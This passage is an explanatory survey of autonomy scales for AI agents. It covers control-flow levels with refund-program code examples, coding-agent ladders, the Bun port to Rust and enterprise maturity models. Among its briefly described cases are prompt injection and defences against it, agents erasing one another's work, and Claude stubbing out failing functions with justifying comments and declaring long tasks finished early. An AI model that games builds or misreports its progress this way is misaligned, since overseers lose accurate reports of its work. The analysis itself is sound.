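Liu and colleagues adopted the levels in July 2026 for the TrustX risk classification, in which the person assessing an agent picks its level from the list. An L5 rating is enough to put an agent in the highest of three risk tiers, but a low level doesn't guarantee a low tier. In one of their examples, a purely advisory decision support system at L1–L2 is in the highest tier because it handles regulated data. An L1 tool that suggests code is in the middle tier, partly because it may have access to confidential code.

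The user-role level has little effect on these results because TrustX already scores autonomy as one of its twelve kinds of risk. Across its seven worked examples, the autonomy score rises with the level, from 1 at L1 and L2 to 2 at L3 and 3 at L5. Any score of 3 puts an agent in the highest tier, so both L5 examples would be in that tier even without the separate rule.

Safin and Balta, of the Bavarian research institute fortiss, pair the autonomy levels with five levels of agency, which range from answering questions about supplied text to making payments and other changes that are hard to undo. They argue that developers should not set the two independently, because a person has fewer chances to correct an agent with high autonomy. An agent that monitors new laws and can only read outside sources might safely run by itself, while one that files contracts probably needs someone to approve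 each filing. Developers can still adjust autonomy and agency separately, as in Feng and colleagues' framework, but some combinations are unwise.

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil found the user roles clear and widely applicable, but objected that the roles come with no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what harm might follow at each level. They built their own scale, with a procedure in which reviewers start from the system's capability and lower its permitted autonomy until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at the lowest level, the company doesn't deploy the system until it has been redesigned.

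## Developer scales based on how much of the program the model controls

An agent's level on the user-role scale is a poor guide to how its software works. Two agents may both ask for approval before every payment, although one follows steps that a programmer wrote and the other chooses its own. Developers have to decide how much the model controls when they build an agent, and several have published scales to describe that choice. These scales grade a program by its control flow, meaning the order in which its steps run and what determines that order. Ordinary software follows an order set by the developer's code, but a program built around a language model can let the model's output determine some of its steps. The more decisions depend on that output, the more "agentic" the program is.

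Harrison Chase, a co-founder of LangChain, which makes tools for building software that uses language models, showed an early version of his scale at a conference in 2023. According to AI Engineer, his table had six rows and compared what controls the program's output, the choice of steps to run and the set of steps available. He treated it as provisional because the field was changing quickly.

### The Hugging Face levels

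Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for using them, has the clearest of these scales in the documentation for smolagents, its library for building agents. The page *What are agents?* defines agents as "programs where LLM outputs control the workflow" and gives each kind of program zero to three stars. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), whose four authors all worked at Hugging Face, uses a five-level version.

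| Stars | Hugging Face's name | What the model's output controls | Mitchell and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | Simple processor |
| 1 | Router | Which branch of the program runs | Router |
| 2 | Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Tool call |
| 2 | Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues | Multi-step agent |
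| 3 | Multi-agent | Whether another agent starts | No separate level |
| 3 | Code agent | The code that runs, including new tools | Fully autonomous agent |

Hugging Face describes agency as a continuous spectrum, but its star ratings depend on the kind of decision the model makes, not on how many options it has. A router with 200 destinations gets one star, while a loop that chooses between two tools and must stop within three steps gets two stars, although it has only 14 possible sequences of actions.

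Mitchell and colleagues were right to drop the multi-agent row. Hugging Face's example code for it is a single branch that either starts another agent or doesn't, which is what a router does. You also can't tell how much freedom either agent has from the fact that one started the other. In their five-level version, programs at any level can be combined into a multi-agent system.

Mitchell and colleagues also added a column showing who is in control. At the tool-call level, it lists people as controlling "what" functions the program performs and the system as controlling "how". But the example code beside it lets the model choose both the function and its inputs, so the system also controls some of the "what".

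Hugging Face's scale defines its top level in two ways. In the table, the model creates and runs new code, while in the text, a fully autonomous system does so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes code but can run it only in a sealed environment with four permitted functions meets only the first definition. The difference affects many ordinary products, because Hugging Face itself favors agents that write their actions as code. Code can nest one action inside another and store an image for a later step, and models have seen a lot of it in training.

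### One refund request at every level

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The shop could handle the message with any of five programs.

In a simple processor, the code decides whether to pay and how much, and the model only writes the email:

```
if order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    refund(order, order.price)
    result = "refund sent"
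else:
    result = "refund refused"
send(model("Write a polite email with this result", result))
```

A router gives the model one decision, which is whether the message reports damage. The answer determines which branch runs, but the code still sets the amount:

```
if model("Does this message report damage?", message) == "yes":
    refund(order, order.price)
else:
    send_to_staff(message)
```

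With a tool call, the model picks an action from a list and fills in the details. It might refund $20 because only the lid is cracked. The program then ends, so if the model asks for a photo, it never sees the reply:

```
tool, inputs = model("Choose one", message, [refund, replace, request_photo])
run(tool, inputs)
```

A multi-step agent repeats this in a loop, and the model also decides when to stop. It could look up the order, discover that the shop has already sent a replacement, check whether the courier delivered it, and only then decide about the refund. The developer still wrote every tool it uses:

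```
memory = [message]
while model("Is there more to do?", memory) == "yes":
    action = model("Choose the next action", memory, tools)
    result = run(action)
    memory = memory + [action, result]
```

At the highest level, the model writes the actions themselves:

```
program = model("Write a program that resolves this request", message)
run(program)
```

If this program can access all of the shop's orders, the model could write a script that finds everyone who bought a kettle from the same faulty batch and refunds them all, even though nobody at the shop wrote a function for that. The refunds might be excellent service, or they might be an expensive mistake.

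### Workflows and agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) makes one distinction, compared with Hugging Face's several. It separates agents, which direct their own work, from workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths". It calls both "agentic systems" and names five workflow patterns. The last column of this table applies Hugging Face's wording to them.

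| Pattern | How it works | Use in a refund department | Approximate stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Model calls run in a fixed sequence, each using the previous output | Summarize the complaint, then draft a reply | 0 |
| Routing | A classifier sends each input to a specialized process | Separate refund requests from technical questions | 1 |
| Parallelization | Several calls run at once, and code combines the results | Three calls judge a photo of the kettle, and the majority wins | 0, or 1 if the result selects a branch |
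| Orchestrator-workers | A central model divides the task and delegates the parts | Assign checks of the order, the courier and the warranty | 2 or 3 |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One call drafts and another criticizes, in a loop | Revise a reply until it complies with the refund policy | 2 |

Anthropic's workflows therefore cover most of the Hugging Face scale. In the evaluator-optimizer pattern, a model's evaluation can determine whether the program runs another round, which is two stars on that scale. Anthropic still calls this a workflow because the developer defined the steps in each round. A product described as "only a workflow" may still let a model influence its flow.

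A workflow can contain agents. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line where the order of the stations is fixed but the worker at each station makes decisions. For example, a refund workflow could have three fixed stages, each with an agent that chooses its own tools.

Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, reports that nearly all the agentic systems his company sees in production combine workflows and agents. He therefore dislikes arguing about whether a system is an agent and prefers to ask how agentic it is.

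Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes "dynamic workflows", a feature released in mid-2026 that fits neither side of Anthropic's own distinction between workflows and agents. Claude writes a JavaScript program that starts and coordinates other instances of Claude. Given a thousand refund requests, for example, Claude could write a program that sends each one to a separate agent and has a second agent check the result. While the program runs, its code fixes the order of the stages, as in a workflow. But a model wrote that code for this one job, which makes the system a code agent with three stars on the Hugging Face scale.

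The feature is meant to make long jobs more reliable. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes declares a long task finished too early, for example after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It also tends to prefer its own findings when judging them, and it can lose track of the original goal. A written program keeps a list of all 50 items and can give each a fresh agent. Engineers used such workflows for the Bun conversion. The model thus controls the program's design but gives up some control over its execution, and a single scale of control cannot show both. For these systems, whether a person read the code before it ran is more informative.

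### Google's levels

*Introduction to Agents* (Blount, Gulli and colleagues, 2025), a Google whitepaper for developers, describes five levels. A Level 0 system is a language model alone, which can recount the history of the New York Yankees but can't give last night's score. At Level 1, it has tools and can search for the score. At Level 2, it plans tasks whose parts depend on one another. To find a good coffee shop halfway between two offices, for example, it must first work out the midpoint and then search there. Level 3 is a team of agents in which a manager agent delegates to specialists. A Level 4 system identifies an ability it lacks and builds a new tool or agent to supply it.

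In the kettle case, a Level 1 agent could look up the order, and a Level 2 agent could then use the delivery date to check the refund policy before paying the refund. A Level 3 system could divide the work among agents for orders, fraud and payments. If none of those agents could assess photos of damage, a Level 4 system would build a new agent to do it.

Only some of these steps involve control flow. Level 1 adds tools, and Level 3 adds more agents. The program can stay the same between Levels 1 and 2 because both use the same loop of thinking, acting and observing the result. One agent with a search engine and a map could answer the baseball question at Level 1 and the coffee question at Level 2. The coffee question needs better planning, which depends on the model's capability. Routers and fixed chains have no clear place on the scale, since the whitepaper contrasts agents with models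 in a "static workflow".

The whitepaper offers the levels to architects and product leaders deciding what kind of agent to build. A rough list is good enough for that, since developers who only need to look up orders can see that they don't need a team of agents. It works less well for comparing finished products, because two products with identical code could get different levels.

### Loops and the number of possible paths

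NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* comes closest to measuring control flow alone. At Level 0, a request triggers one call to one model. At Level 1, several calls run in a fixed order. At Level 2, the model's output can determine which branch runs, but no branch leads back to an earlier step. At Level 3, the program can loop, and the model's output determines when control returns to the user.

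Loops multiply the number of paths a program can take. A Level 2 program with three decisions in a row and three options for each has 27 paths, few enough for a tester to examine them all. An agent that chooses one of five tools at each step has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences after ten steps. NVIDIA concludes that it is generally impossible to list the paths of a Level 3 system in advance.

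The number of paths matters for security because an attacker may hide instructions in text that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection. In a Level 1 or 2 program, a developer can see beforehand where a customer's message will end up, but in a loop the message can influence almost any later step. One defense is taint tracing, in which the software marks a run that has received untrusted data, then blocks sensitive tools or asks a person to approve them again.

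NVIDIA puts all loops at the same level, but Chase's *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. Its six levels are code, a single model call, a chain of calls, a router, a state machine and an autonomous agent. A state machine loops, but the developer's code limits which actions are available and what can follow them. An autonomous agent can change its own prompts, tools or code. The distinction is useful because a shop can at least read the list of things a state machine might do.

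The next table applies the four scales to the refund programs.

| Refund program | Hugging Face | Chase | NVIDIA | Blount and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the email | 0 stars | Single call | Level 0 | Level 0 |
| Model selects a branch | 1 star | Router | Level 2 | No clear place |
| Model selects one tool | 2 stars | Router | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Model loops with fixed tools | 2 stars | State machine | Level 3 | Level 1 or 2 |
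| Model writes and runs code | 3 stars | Autonomous agent | Level 3 | Level 4 if it builds a missing tool |

The scales mostly agree on the order of the programs but not on which boundaries are important. Hugging Face gives the single tool call and the loop the same number of stars, while NVIDIA treats the loop as the largest step. Some placements are also debatable. The router and the tool-call program fit NVIDIA's Level 2 because the model makes a choice, but they also fit Level 0 because each calls the model only once.

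### A dangerous workflow and a harmless loop

A program can score low on these scales and still lose a lot of money. Suppose the shop uses the model to read the amount owed from the customer's message:

```
amount = model("How much money is the customer owed?", message)
refund(order, amount)
```

The same two steps run for every message, so the model has no effect on the program's flow and the program gets zero stars. One could argue for two stars, because the model supplies an input to a function, as it does in a tool call. The program is at Level 0 on NVIDIA's scale. Yet a customer who claims to be owed $9,000 for a $60 kettle might be paid that amount without anyone reviewing it. The developer could have the code cap the payment at the price of the order, which would reduce the largest possible loss on this order from $9,000 or more to $60 without changing the program's level on any of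 the scales.

Suppose an agent spends the night reading the shop's records to find out why kettle refunds have doubled. It chooses which files to open, in what order and when to stop, so NVIDIA's scale puts it at Level 3, the highest. But it can't pay anyone, send a message or delete a file. NVIDIA considers misinformation the main danger from a manipulated model that has no tool for sensitive or physical actions. The shop might drop a good supplier because of a mistaken report, although a manager can check the report first. Even with read-only access to the records, an agent that also answered customers could reveal one customer's address to another.

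Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risks to people increase as users give up control. NVIDIA says that a higher autonomy level does not in itself mean more risk, and that most of the risk comes from the tools. The two refund examples fit NVIDIA's position, since the program with less freedom is more dangerous.

Defenders of the control-flow scales can argue that it is unfair to fault them for measuring risk badly, because they describe architecture and exist to guide engineering choices. This is a good defense of the Hugging Face and Chase scales, neither of which rates how dangerous a level is. Hugging Face follows its table with advice on when to use agents and when to avoid them, and Chase writes that none of his levels is strictly better than the others.

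NVIDIA designed its scale for security, but it uses the level to estimate how hard a system is to analyze and assesses the tools separately. It contrasts this with the Hugging Face scale, which it describes as combining the risks of tools with the complexity of the program. This overstates how well the Hugging Face scale covers tool risk, because the stars show that a model can call a tool but not what the tool does. An agent that reads a file and one that transfers money can both have two stars.

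The level is still useful in a risk review because it indicates which precautions are practical. For Level 1 programs, NVIDIA recommends ordering the steps to keep untrusted data away from sensitive tools, and for Level 2, listing the paths and isolating or cleaning the data on the risky ones. Loops usually can't be rearranged in this way, so at Level 3 it recommends cleaning untrusted data as it arrives and tracing where it goes. If neither is possible, it recommends having a person approve every sensitive action.

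Anthropic suggests a similar precaution, called quarantine, for workflows that sort incoming requests. Agents that read untrusted public content cannot take privileged actions, and other agents act on the information. In the shop, one agent could read customers' emails and fill in a short form, and another could use the form to issue refunds.

### Who uses these scales, and the advice that comes with them

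Developers of agent software are the main users of these scales. Anthropic's distinction has spread furthest. LangChain uses it in its documentation, and Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents* shows how to build Anthropic's patterns in a Java framework. Willison, a software developer, complained mainly that people rarely say what they mean by "agents". In his note on *Building effective agents*, he praised Anthropic for defining the term clearly and keeping to its definition. Microsoft describes a spectrum from "model decides everything" to "code decides everything". Google's level names appear in teaching material such as Osmani's *Lesson 1*, and NVIDIA recommends its four levels to companies that need to secure their agents.

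Most of these publishers also advise developers to give the model no more control than the task needs. Hugging Face uses the example of a website for surfing trips. If every visitor wants either information or a salesperson, a search bar and a contact form are enough, and the developer should write ordinary code. But a visitor might plan to come on Monday, warn that a forgotten passport could delay them until Wednesday, and ask to surf on Tuesday morning with cancellation insurance. A fixed set of branches is unlikely to cover that request, but an agent with access to weather forecasts, travel distances and staff schedules might handle it.

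In 2024, Anthropic similarly recommended using the simplest solution possible, since agents cost more and their errors can compound. It said a single model call with retrieved documents and examples was enough for many applications. OpenAI's guide, which Chase quotes, tells developers to confirm that a task needs an agent before building one.

Anthropic has since changed its advice. In March 2026, it told developers to try a multi-step process first as a single agent, with the steps written into its instructions, and to build a workflow only if the agent can't do the job reliably. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that single agents handle most business workflows effectively. Anthropic still advises starting simple, but it now treats the design with the fewest parts to build as the simplest, even if the model controls more of what happens. For a refund department with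 clear rules, this newer advice may lead to an agent, while Hugging Face's advice leads to ordinary code.

Chase doubts that better models will make workflows obsolete. He expects a simple loop to be enough mainly where the model was trained on very similar tasks, as OpenAI's Deep Research was. Most companies' tasks are less standard. Airbnb and Klarna, for example, handle customer support differently, and a general model hasn't learned either company's approach. Chase's company sells tools for building both workflows and agents, so it benefits if developers continue to need both.

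The publishers base their advice mostly on experience with customers, not on published comparisons. Anthropic's later white paper, *Building Effective AI Agents*, gives one of the few figures, which supports a more complex design. It reports that multi-agent systems outperformed single agents by 90.2 percent in internal research on complex tasks with several independent lines of inquiry. A refund request for a cracked kettle is not that kind of task. Hugging Face's advice is perhaps the most credible because it discourages people from using the company's own agent library when they don't need it. A shop could get better evidence by running two of the refund programs on the same few hundred old messages and comparing their mistakes.

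## Autonomy ladders for AI software engineering

Programmers who use coding agents have written scales for their own work, which they often call ladders. Most of the rungs describe how much of the code a person still writes, reads and approves, regardless of how the agent itself works.

### Why programming has its own ladders

A machine can check much of a programmer's work. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, rejects many kinds of mistakes, and automated tests run the program and compare its results with the expected ones. A coding agent can read the error messages and try again without asking anyone. Microsoft's *AI at Work* argues that agents learn from tests what good work looks like in code, but will have to learn it from people everywhere else. Even in code, tests can't check everything. PostHog's *How much can you delegate to agents?*, which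 rates tasks by how easily someone can check and undo them, gives the example of renaming a parameter to make it clearer, where judging the new name takes human taste.

Programming has also changed unusually fast. In the podcast interview *From IDEs to AI Agents with Steve Yegge* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2026), Yegge, a former engineer at Amazon and Google, says that AI tools completed lines of code in 2023, offered chat about code in 2024 and worked as agents in 2025. Orchestrators, programs in which agents run other agents, came next. Programmers in the same office could be two or three of these stages apart in how they used AI, and they needed terms to describe the difference.

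### Sourcegraph's ladder of 2023

Sourcegraph, the maker of the coding assistant Cody, published an early ladder in *How we’re thinking about the levels of code AI*. It borrows its six levels from the SAE scale for cars. AI Engineer's summary of a 2023 conference talk on the levels includes a prediction by Sourcegraph's chief executive that AI would write 99 percent of code within five years.

At Level 0, the engineer writes everything. At Level 1, the AI completes lines and short blocks, while the engineer designs the program, writes much of it and checks each completion. At Level 2, the AI writes longer pieces on request and the engineer reviews all of them. At Level 3, the engineer gives the AI a goal (such as adding a field to users' profiles), answers its questions and reviews the final code at a high level, but no longer checks every step. At Level 4, nobody is expected to read even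 the final code. At Level 5, which Sourcegraph considered distant, the AI sets its own goals.

Sourcegraph defined the levels so that a tool must reach each one before the next, and suggested that buyers use the order to spot exaggerated claims. For instance, a tool that completes single functions badly is unlikely to add whole features well. The order is less convincing at Level 4, where AI both takes on harder tasks and works without human review. A team could stop reviewing AI's spelling fixes in menu text long before AI could handle harder work.

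### Yegge's eight levels

Yegge's ladder grades people. He drew it for a group of programmers in Australia after noticing that some had a code editor open, some had an agent in a narrow part of the screen, and some had an agent in a much wider part. He published it in 2026 in "Welcome to Gas Town", his launch post for the orchestrator Gas Town.

An engineer at level 1 uses no AI, and so writes and reads all the code. At level 2, an agent inside the editor asks the engineer for permission before it acts. At level 3, the engineer lets it act without asking. At level 4, the engineer follows what the agent is doing and reads fewer of its changes. By level 5, the engineer writes instructions instead of code and looks at the code afterward.

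At level 6, the engineer gets bored waiting and starts a second agent, then more, until one of them is always waiting for an answer. At level 7, the engineer struggles to manage them all. Yegge, for example, once sent an instruction to the wrong agent, which carried out a big task inside an unrelated project. At level 8, the engineer hands the coordination to an orchestrator. In Gas Town, the engineer gives instructions to one agent, the "mayor", which passes work to the others. Yegge explains levels 6 to 8 in terms of coordination and hardly mentions who reviews the code.

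Accounts of level 5 differ. In the podcast, the engineer still opens the code in an editor later. O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*, an account of another conversation, reports that the engineer stops using the editor for good at level 5. Yegge told that audience that "code is a liquid" and that programmers who stop to look at it fall behind. The difference matters to anyone who depends on the software, because reading the code later can catch mistakes that the tests missed.

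### Shapiro's levels, up to the dark factory

Dan Shapiro published a ladder in January 2026 that also borrows from driving automation. It has six levels, numbered from zero. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that shares its title with Shapiro's, quotes him as saying he has seen dozens of companies struggle to use AI for coding, each moving through the same levels. The table follows Willison's summary and adds in parentheses Shapiro's plainer names for the lower levels, as reported by Phoenix in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*.

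| Level | The engineer writes | The engineer reads | The engineer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Spicy autocomplete (manual) | Nearly all the code | Every suggestion | Every character |
| 1: Coding intern (assisted) | Everything important | All AI-written code | Each snippet or routine piece |
| 2: Junior developer (paired) | Code, together with the model | Every line | Each change |
| 3: Developer (supervised) | Little or no code | Code, as a full-time reviewer | Each change |
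| 4: Engineering team | Specifications and plans, with the agents | Mainly plans and results | Plans and finished work |
| 5: Dark software factory | Specifications | No code | Evidence that the software works |

The time engineers spend reading code increases up to Level 3, where it fills the day, and drops only after that, so their workload does not fall steadily as autonomy rises. A company that moves from Level 2 to Level 3 might therefore find its engineers spending more time than ever on machine-written code.

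The top rung, Level 5, is named after a factory staffed by robots, which don't need the lights on. Shapiro knew of a handful of people working this way, in teams of fewer than five. Willison visited one team, later identified as the AI team at the company StrongDM, where nobody ever looks at the AI-produced code. The agents spend much of their effort on tests, demonstrations and simulations of the other systems their software must work with. The people design this process and look for better ways to prove that the software works. Shapiro's *Dark Factories* describes another technique for improving quality, giving three AIs the same request and keeping the best answer.

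### Osmani's two axes

Yegge's levels 1 to 5 mostly record how much an engineer trusts one agent, and levels 6 to 8 record how many agents the engineer runs. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, considered this ladder a fairly good guide to risk in early 2026. By July he thought a single level could no longer represent both trust and the number of agents, because coordinating many agents had become a separate skill. He also thought almost every debate about autonomy he had seen confused the two.

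He therefore proposed two axes, agency and orchestration. Agency is how far a single agent goes without its user, which is closer to what most other writers call autonomy. Orchestration is how many agents run and who coordinates them. One engineer might leave a single agent alone all weekend to make a web page load faster. Another might run twelve agents that each stop for approval before changing a file. Yegge's ladder ranks the second engineer higher, even though each of the twelve agents has much less freedom.

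The two axes also bring different problems. An agent that works alone for a long time may drift away from its goal, so it needs a stopping condition that a machine can measure. Agents working side by side may edit the same files or make the same decision twice. A stopping condition doesn't prevent this, so these agents need separate files and clear ownership. Osmani advises teams to move up one axis at a time, adding new safeguards at each step.

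After separating the axes, however, he combines them again in six levels:

- At Level 0, the agent suggests and the engineer decides.
- At Level 1, it edits and runs commands but asks before anything consequential.
- At Level 2, it completes a bounded task, and the engineer checks evidence such as test results and screenshots.
- At Level 3, it keeps working until it meets a measurable goal.
- At Level 4, the engineer divides the work among several agents, each with its own queue for review.
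- At Level 5, a manager agent wakes when a new task arrives, assigns workers, checks their output and calls a person only when something goes wrong.

The first four of Osmani's levels raise agency and the last two raise orchestration. The engineer with twelve cautious agents is therefore at Level 4 by the number of agents and Level 1 by their permissions. "Low agency, high orchestration" describes that engineer better than either level. Osmani's axes improve on the older ladders, but his levels have much the same weakness.

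### Levels of authority, AL0 to AL4

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* grades autonomy by permissions rather than by habits or the number of agents. It defines autonomy by four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to split it into smaller ones, to start new tasks without being told, and to change the collaboration itself, for example by adding an agent or reordering the work.

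| Level | Carry out | Split | Start | Change the collaboration | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL0: Passive tool | No | No | No | No | Make every decision |
| AL1: Suggestive assistant | Suggestions only | No | No | No | Confirm any use of its output |
| AL2: Delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No | Depends on the context |
| AL3: Proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Approve critical decisions |
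| AL4: Autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversee |

The level applies to one participant in one situation. An agent might be at AL2 when writing code for a prototype and at AL1 when working on a hospital's system, where the rules only let it make suggestions. This is more precise than calling a whole team "level 6", and a manager could check it by looking at the agent's permissions.

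The five levels don't cover every set of permissions, though. An agent can have or lack each of four kinds of authority, which makes 16 combinations. The levels cover only four of these, because AL0 and AL1 both grant no authority. An agent that may split a task but not start one, for example, falls between AL2 and AL3. The metamodel is also a proposal, illustrated with a tool for analyzing software requirements. The paper reports no test of whether teams that use the metamodel do better.

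### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, one engineer and a large number of AI agents rewrote Bun, a popular program for running and building JavaScript software, in Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in enough detail to apply the ladders to it. Jarred Sumner created Bun and had written it in Zig, a language where programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and Sumner thought a conventional rewrite would stop other work on Bun for a year.

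Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then studied how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, other agents reviewed their findings, and Sumner read over the guide and the findings himself. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

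The agents ran in about 50 of Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which Claude writes itself. At the peak, 64 instances of Claude worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the code. For each change, one instance wrote the code, two reviewed it and one applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to find what was wrong with it.

The process went wrong several times. Within minutes of the full start, agents were running version-control commands that hid or erased one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner wanted all the parts to compile, Claude put empty placeholders in place of functions that would not compile and justified these workarounds in long comments. Sumner had Claude block those commands in the workflow instead of repairing the code by hand, and he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph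 of explanation.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without any changes. On one platform, the 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. After all the tests passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that they were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the new code into the main version. The port had taken 11 days. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

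Sumner read a lot of the Rust code next to the original Zig, but he can't have read all of it carefully, because the port added 1,009,272 lines, or about 64 for every minute of the 11 days. For the rest, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and enforcing the guide.

### Where the ladders place the port

| Ladder | Placement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcegraph | Level 3 or 4 | Sumner reviewed the final code, but the job was much harder than Level 3 work |
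| Yegge | Level 8 | Agents ran other agents |
| Shapiro | Level 4 | Sumner planned and managed, but still read code |
| Osmani | Level 4 | Many agents worked in parallel while Sumner watched |
| AL0 to AL4 | AL2 for a writing agent, AL3 for the Claude that ran a workflow | Only Sumner could change how the agents worked together |

The port ranks in the upper half of all five ladders, except for the AL2 rating of the writing agents, and on every ladder Sumner's role was to direct and check the work. The ladders differ on whether the port reached the top rung. Yegge's top rung requires an orchestrator, which Sumner had, and Shapiro's requires that nobody read the code. Osmani's requires a manager agent that calls a person only for exceptions, but Sumner started the workflows himself and monitored them for most of the 11 days.

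If Sumner had read none of the code, the port would have moved to Level 5 on Shapiro's ladder and clearly to Level 4 on Sourcegraph's, but stayed at level 8 on Yegge's. If he had read just as much but used one agent for several months, it would have dropped to level 5 on Yegge's ladder and level 3 on Osmani's, with no obvious change on Shapiro's. A reader told only that a project was "at level 4" therefore can't tell whether the level reflects how much code a person read or how many agents they used.

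The authority levels are the hardest to apply because the port had several kinds of participant. A writing agent translated the file it was given, which is AL2. The Claude that ran a workflow divided the work and started other agents, so it was at AL3. It also edited the workflow, which looks like AL4, but it did so when Sumner asked. A reviewing agent is better classed as AL2 too, with reviewing as its assigned task. It only made suggestions, as an agent at AL1 does, but AL1 requires a person to confirm any use of them, and in the port another agent applied them.

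### Do higher rungs give better results?

The port is good evidence that work on a high rung can produce usable software. Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code since June 17. Sumner reports that startup is 10 percent faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his own installation of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the port. The cloud service Prisma Compute also launched a public test version that runs on the Rust version.

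The port is weaker evidence that a higher rung is better than a lower one, because nobody did the same port with more human involvement. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Even if they would have needed only half that time, the agents saved a lot of time, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, as he discloses at the start.

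The task was unusually suitable for agents because the old program defined the correct behavior and more than a million checks could detect departures from it. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions. In one, an agent had entered a number that a comment beside it called a stand-in. It reduced how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached the limit. The code had passed two AI reviewers and the whole test suite, although a person reading that line might well have asked about it. The team has fixed all 19 regressions, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Much of that improvement comes from Rust and later repairs, so it does not measure the benefit of using 64 agents.

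Gas Town, Yegge's orchestrator, is a less encouraging case. In the podcast interview, recorded in January 2026, Yegge said he had deliberately built something too hard for the models of the time. He had invented the eight levels and spent months on the top one, but in August he wrote that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said it had worked brilliantly with Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 always tried to adjust Gas Town before doing real work, and the project fell apart.

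Some of the advice published with the ladders would not help a team find out which level works best. Yegge calls token use probably the most important indirect measure a company can have, because it shows that people are trying. It does show effort, but a team can also use a lot of tokens on software nobody wants. Osmani warns against treating autonomy as a status symbol and suggests tracking more useful measures, including how often accepted work has to be redone and how many defects reach users.

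Those numbers would still need careful interpretation, because a sensible engineer uses high autonomy for work that is easy to check and low autonomy for riskier work, such as a change to the payment system that could charge customers twice. The high-autonomy work may then show fewer defects simply because it was easier. A fair comparison would assign similar tasks to different rungs. Swarmia's *Five levels of AI coding agent autonomy* points out one practical advantage of its Level 3, at which agents work in the background: they record every branch and change in version control, whereas much of the AI's part in Level 2 work goes undocumented. This makes Level 3 work easier to trace but does not necessarily make it better.

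### Do the ladders grade the engineer or the tool?

A ladder like Yegge's arguably measures an engineer's habits and trust much more than it measures the AI. Yegge more or less agrees. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he knows engineers who are better than he is but are still at level 1 or 2. An engineer could also go from level 2 to level 6 in an afternoon, with no change in skill or in the model, by turning off permission requests and opening more windows.

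The objection also applies to most of Shapiro's ladder, because its levels describe roles for people. It applies less to Sourcegraph's, whose levels describe what a tool must be able to do, and hardly at all to AL0 to AL4, which grade the authority someone has given an agent. A vendor or manager can mislead people by quoting a level from one kind of ladder as if it came from another. "Our engineers work at level 6" would then sound like a claim about how good their agents are.

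People's habits in using these tools are still worth recording, because a test of the model alone would not show how people and the model divide the work. Osmani cites an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made roughly 70 percent of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80 percent of the execution. A customer might also reasonably want to know whether anyone had read the code before it was released.

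Phoenix argues that the autonomy level is a property of the repository, meaning the project's stored code and tests, rather than of the developer or the model. The Bun port supports much of this. Without tests, Sumner would have had to read far more of the million lines or accept many more regressions, even with the same model. But the model also mattered. Bun had most of its tests before 2026, yet Sumner attempted the port only when he had early access to a new model, Claude Fable 5, and even then he did not at first expect it to work.

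## Maturity models for companies that adopt AI agents

The Bun port relied on tests that the project already had. A company that wants to use agents across its business also needs groundwork, such as usable data, clear permissions and staff who know what to do when an agent fails. A maturity model grades an organization on that groundwork, and the level depends on technology, data, staff, governance and spending together.

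*Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, 2025), a briefing from a research center at MIT, describes the use of AI at Guardian, an American life insurer. In a pilot, Guardian used automation to produce employee benefits proposals in 24 hours instead of five to seven days. To use AI more widely, the company also had to upgrade old mainframe systems, bring together scattered data, move people out of their regular jobs and review every use for legal and privacy risks. These changes all count toward the company's maturity, but they don't make the pilot's software more autonomous.

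Conversely, *The enterprise AI maturity model* (2026), a white paper from the agent software company Sema4.ai, points out that a company can have sophisticated agents and still be immature if the agents are isolated, nobody governs them or only a few developers can maintain them.

### Microsoft's five levels

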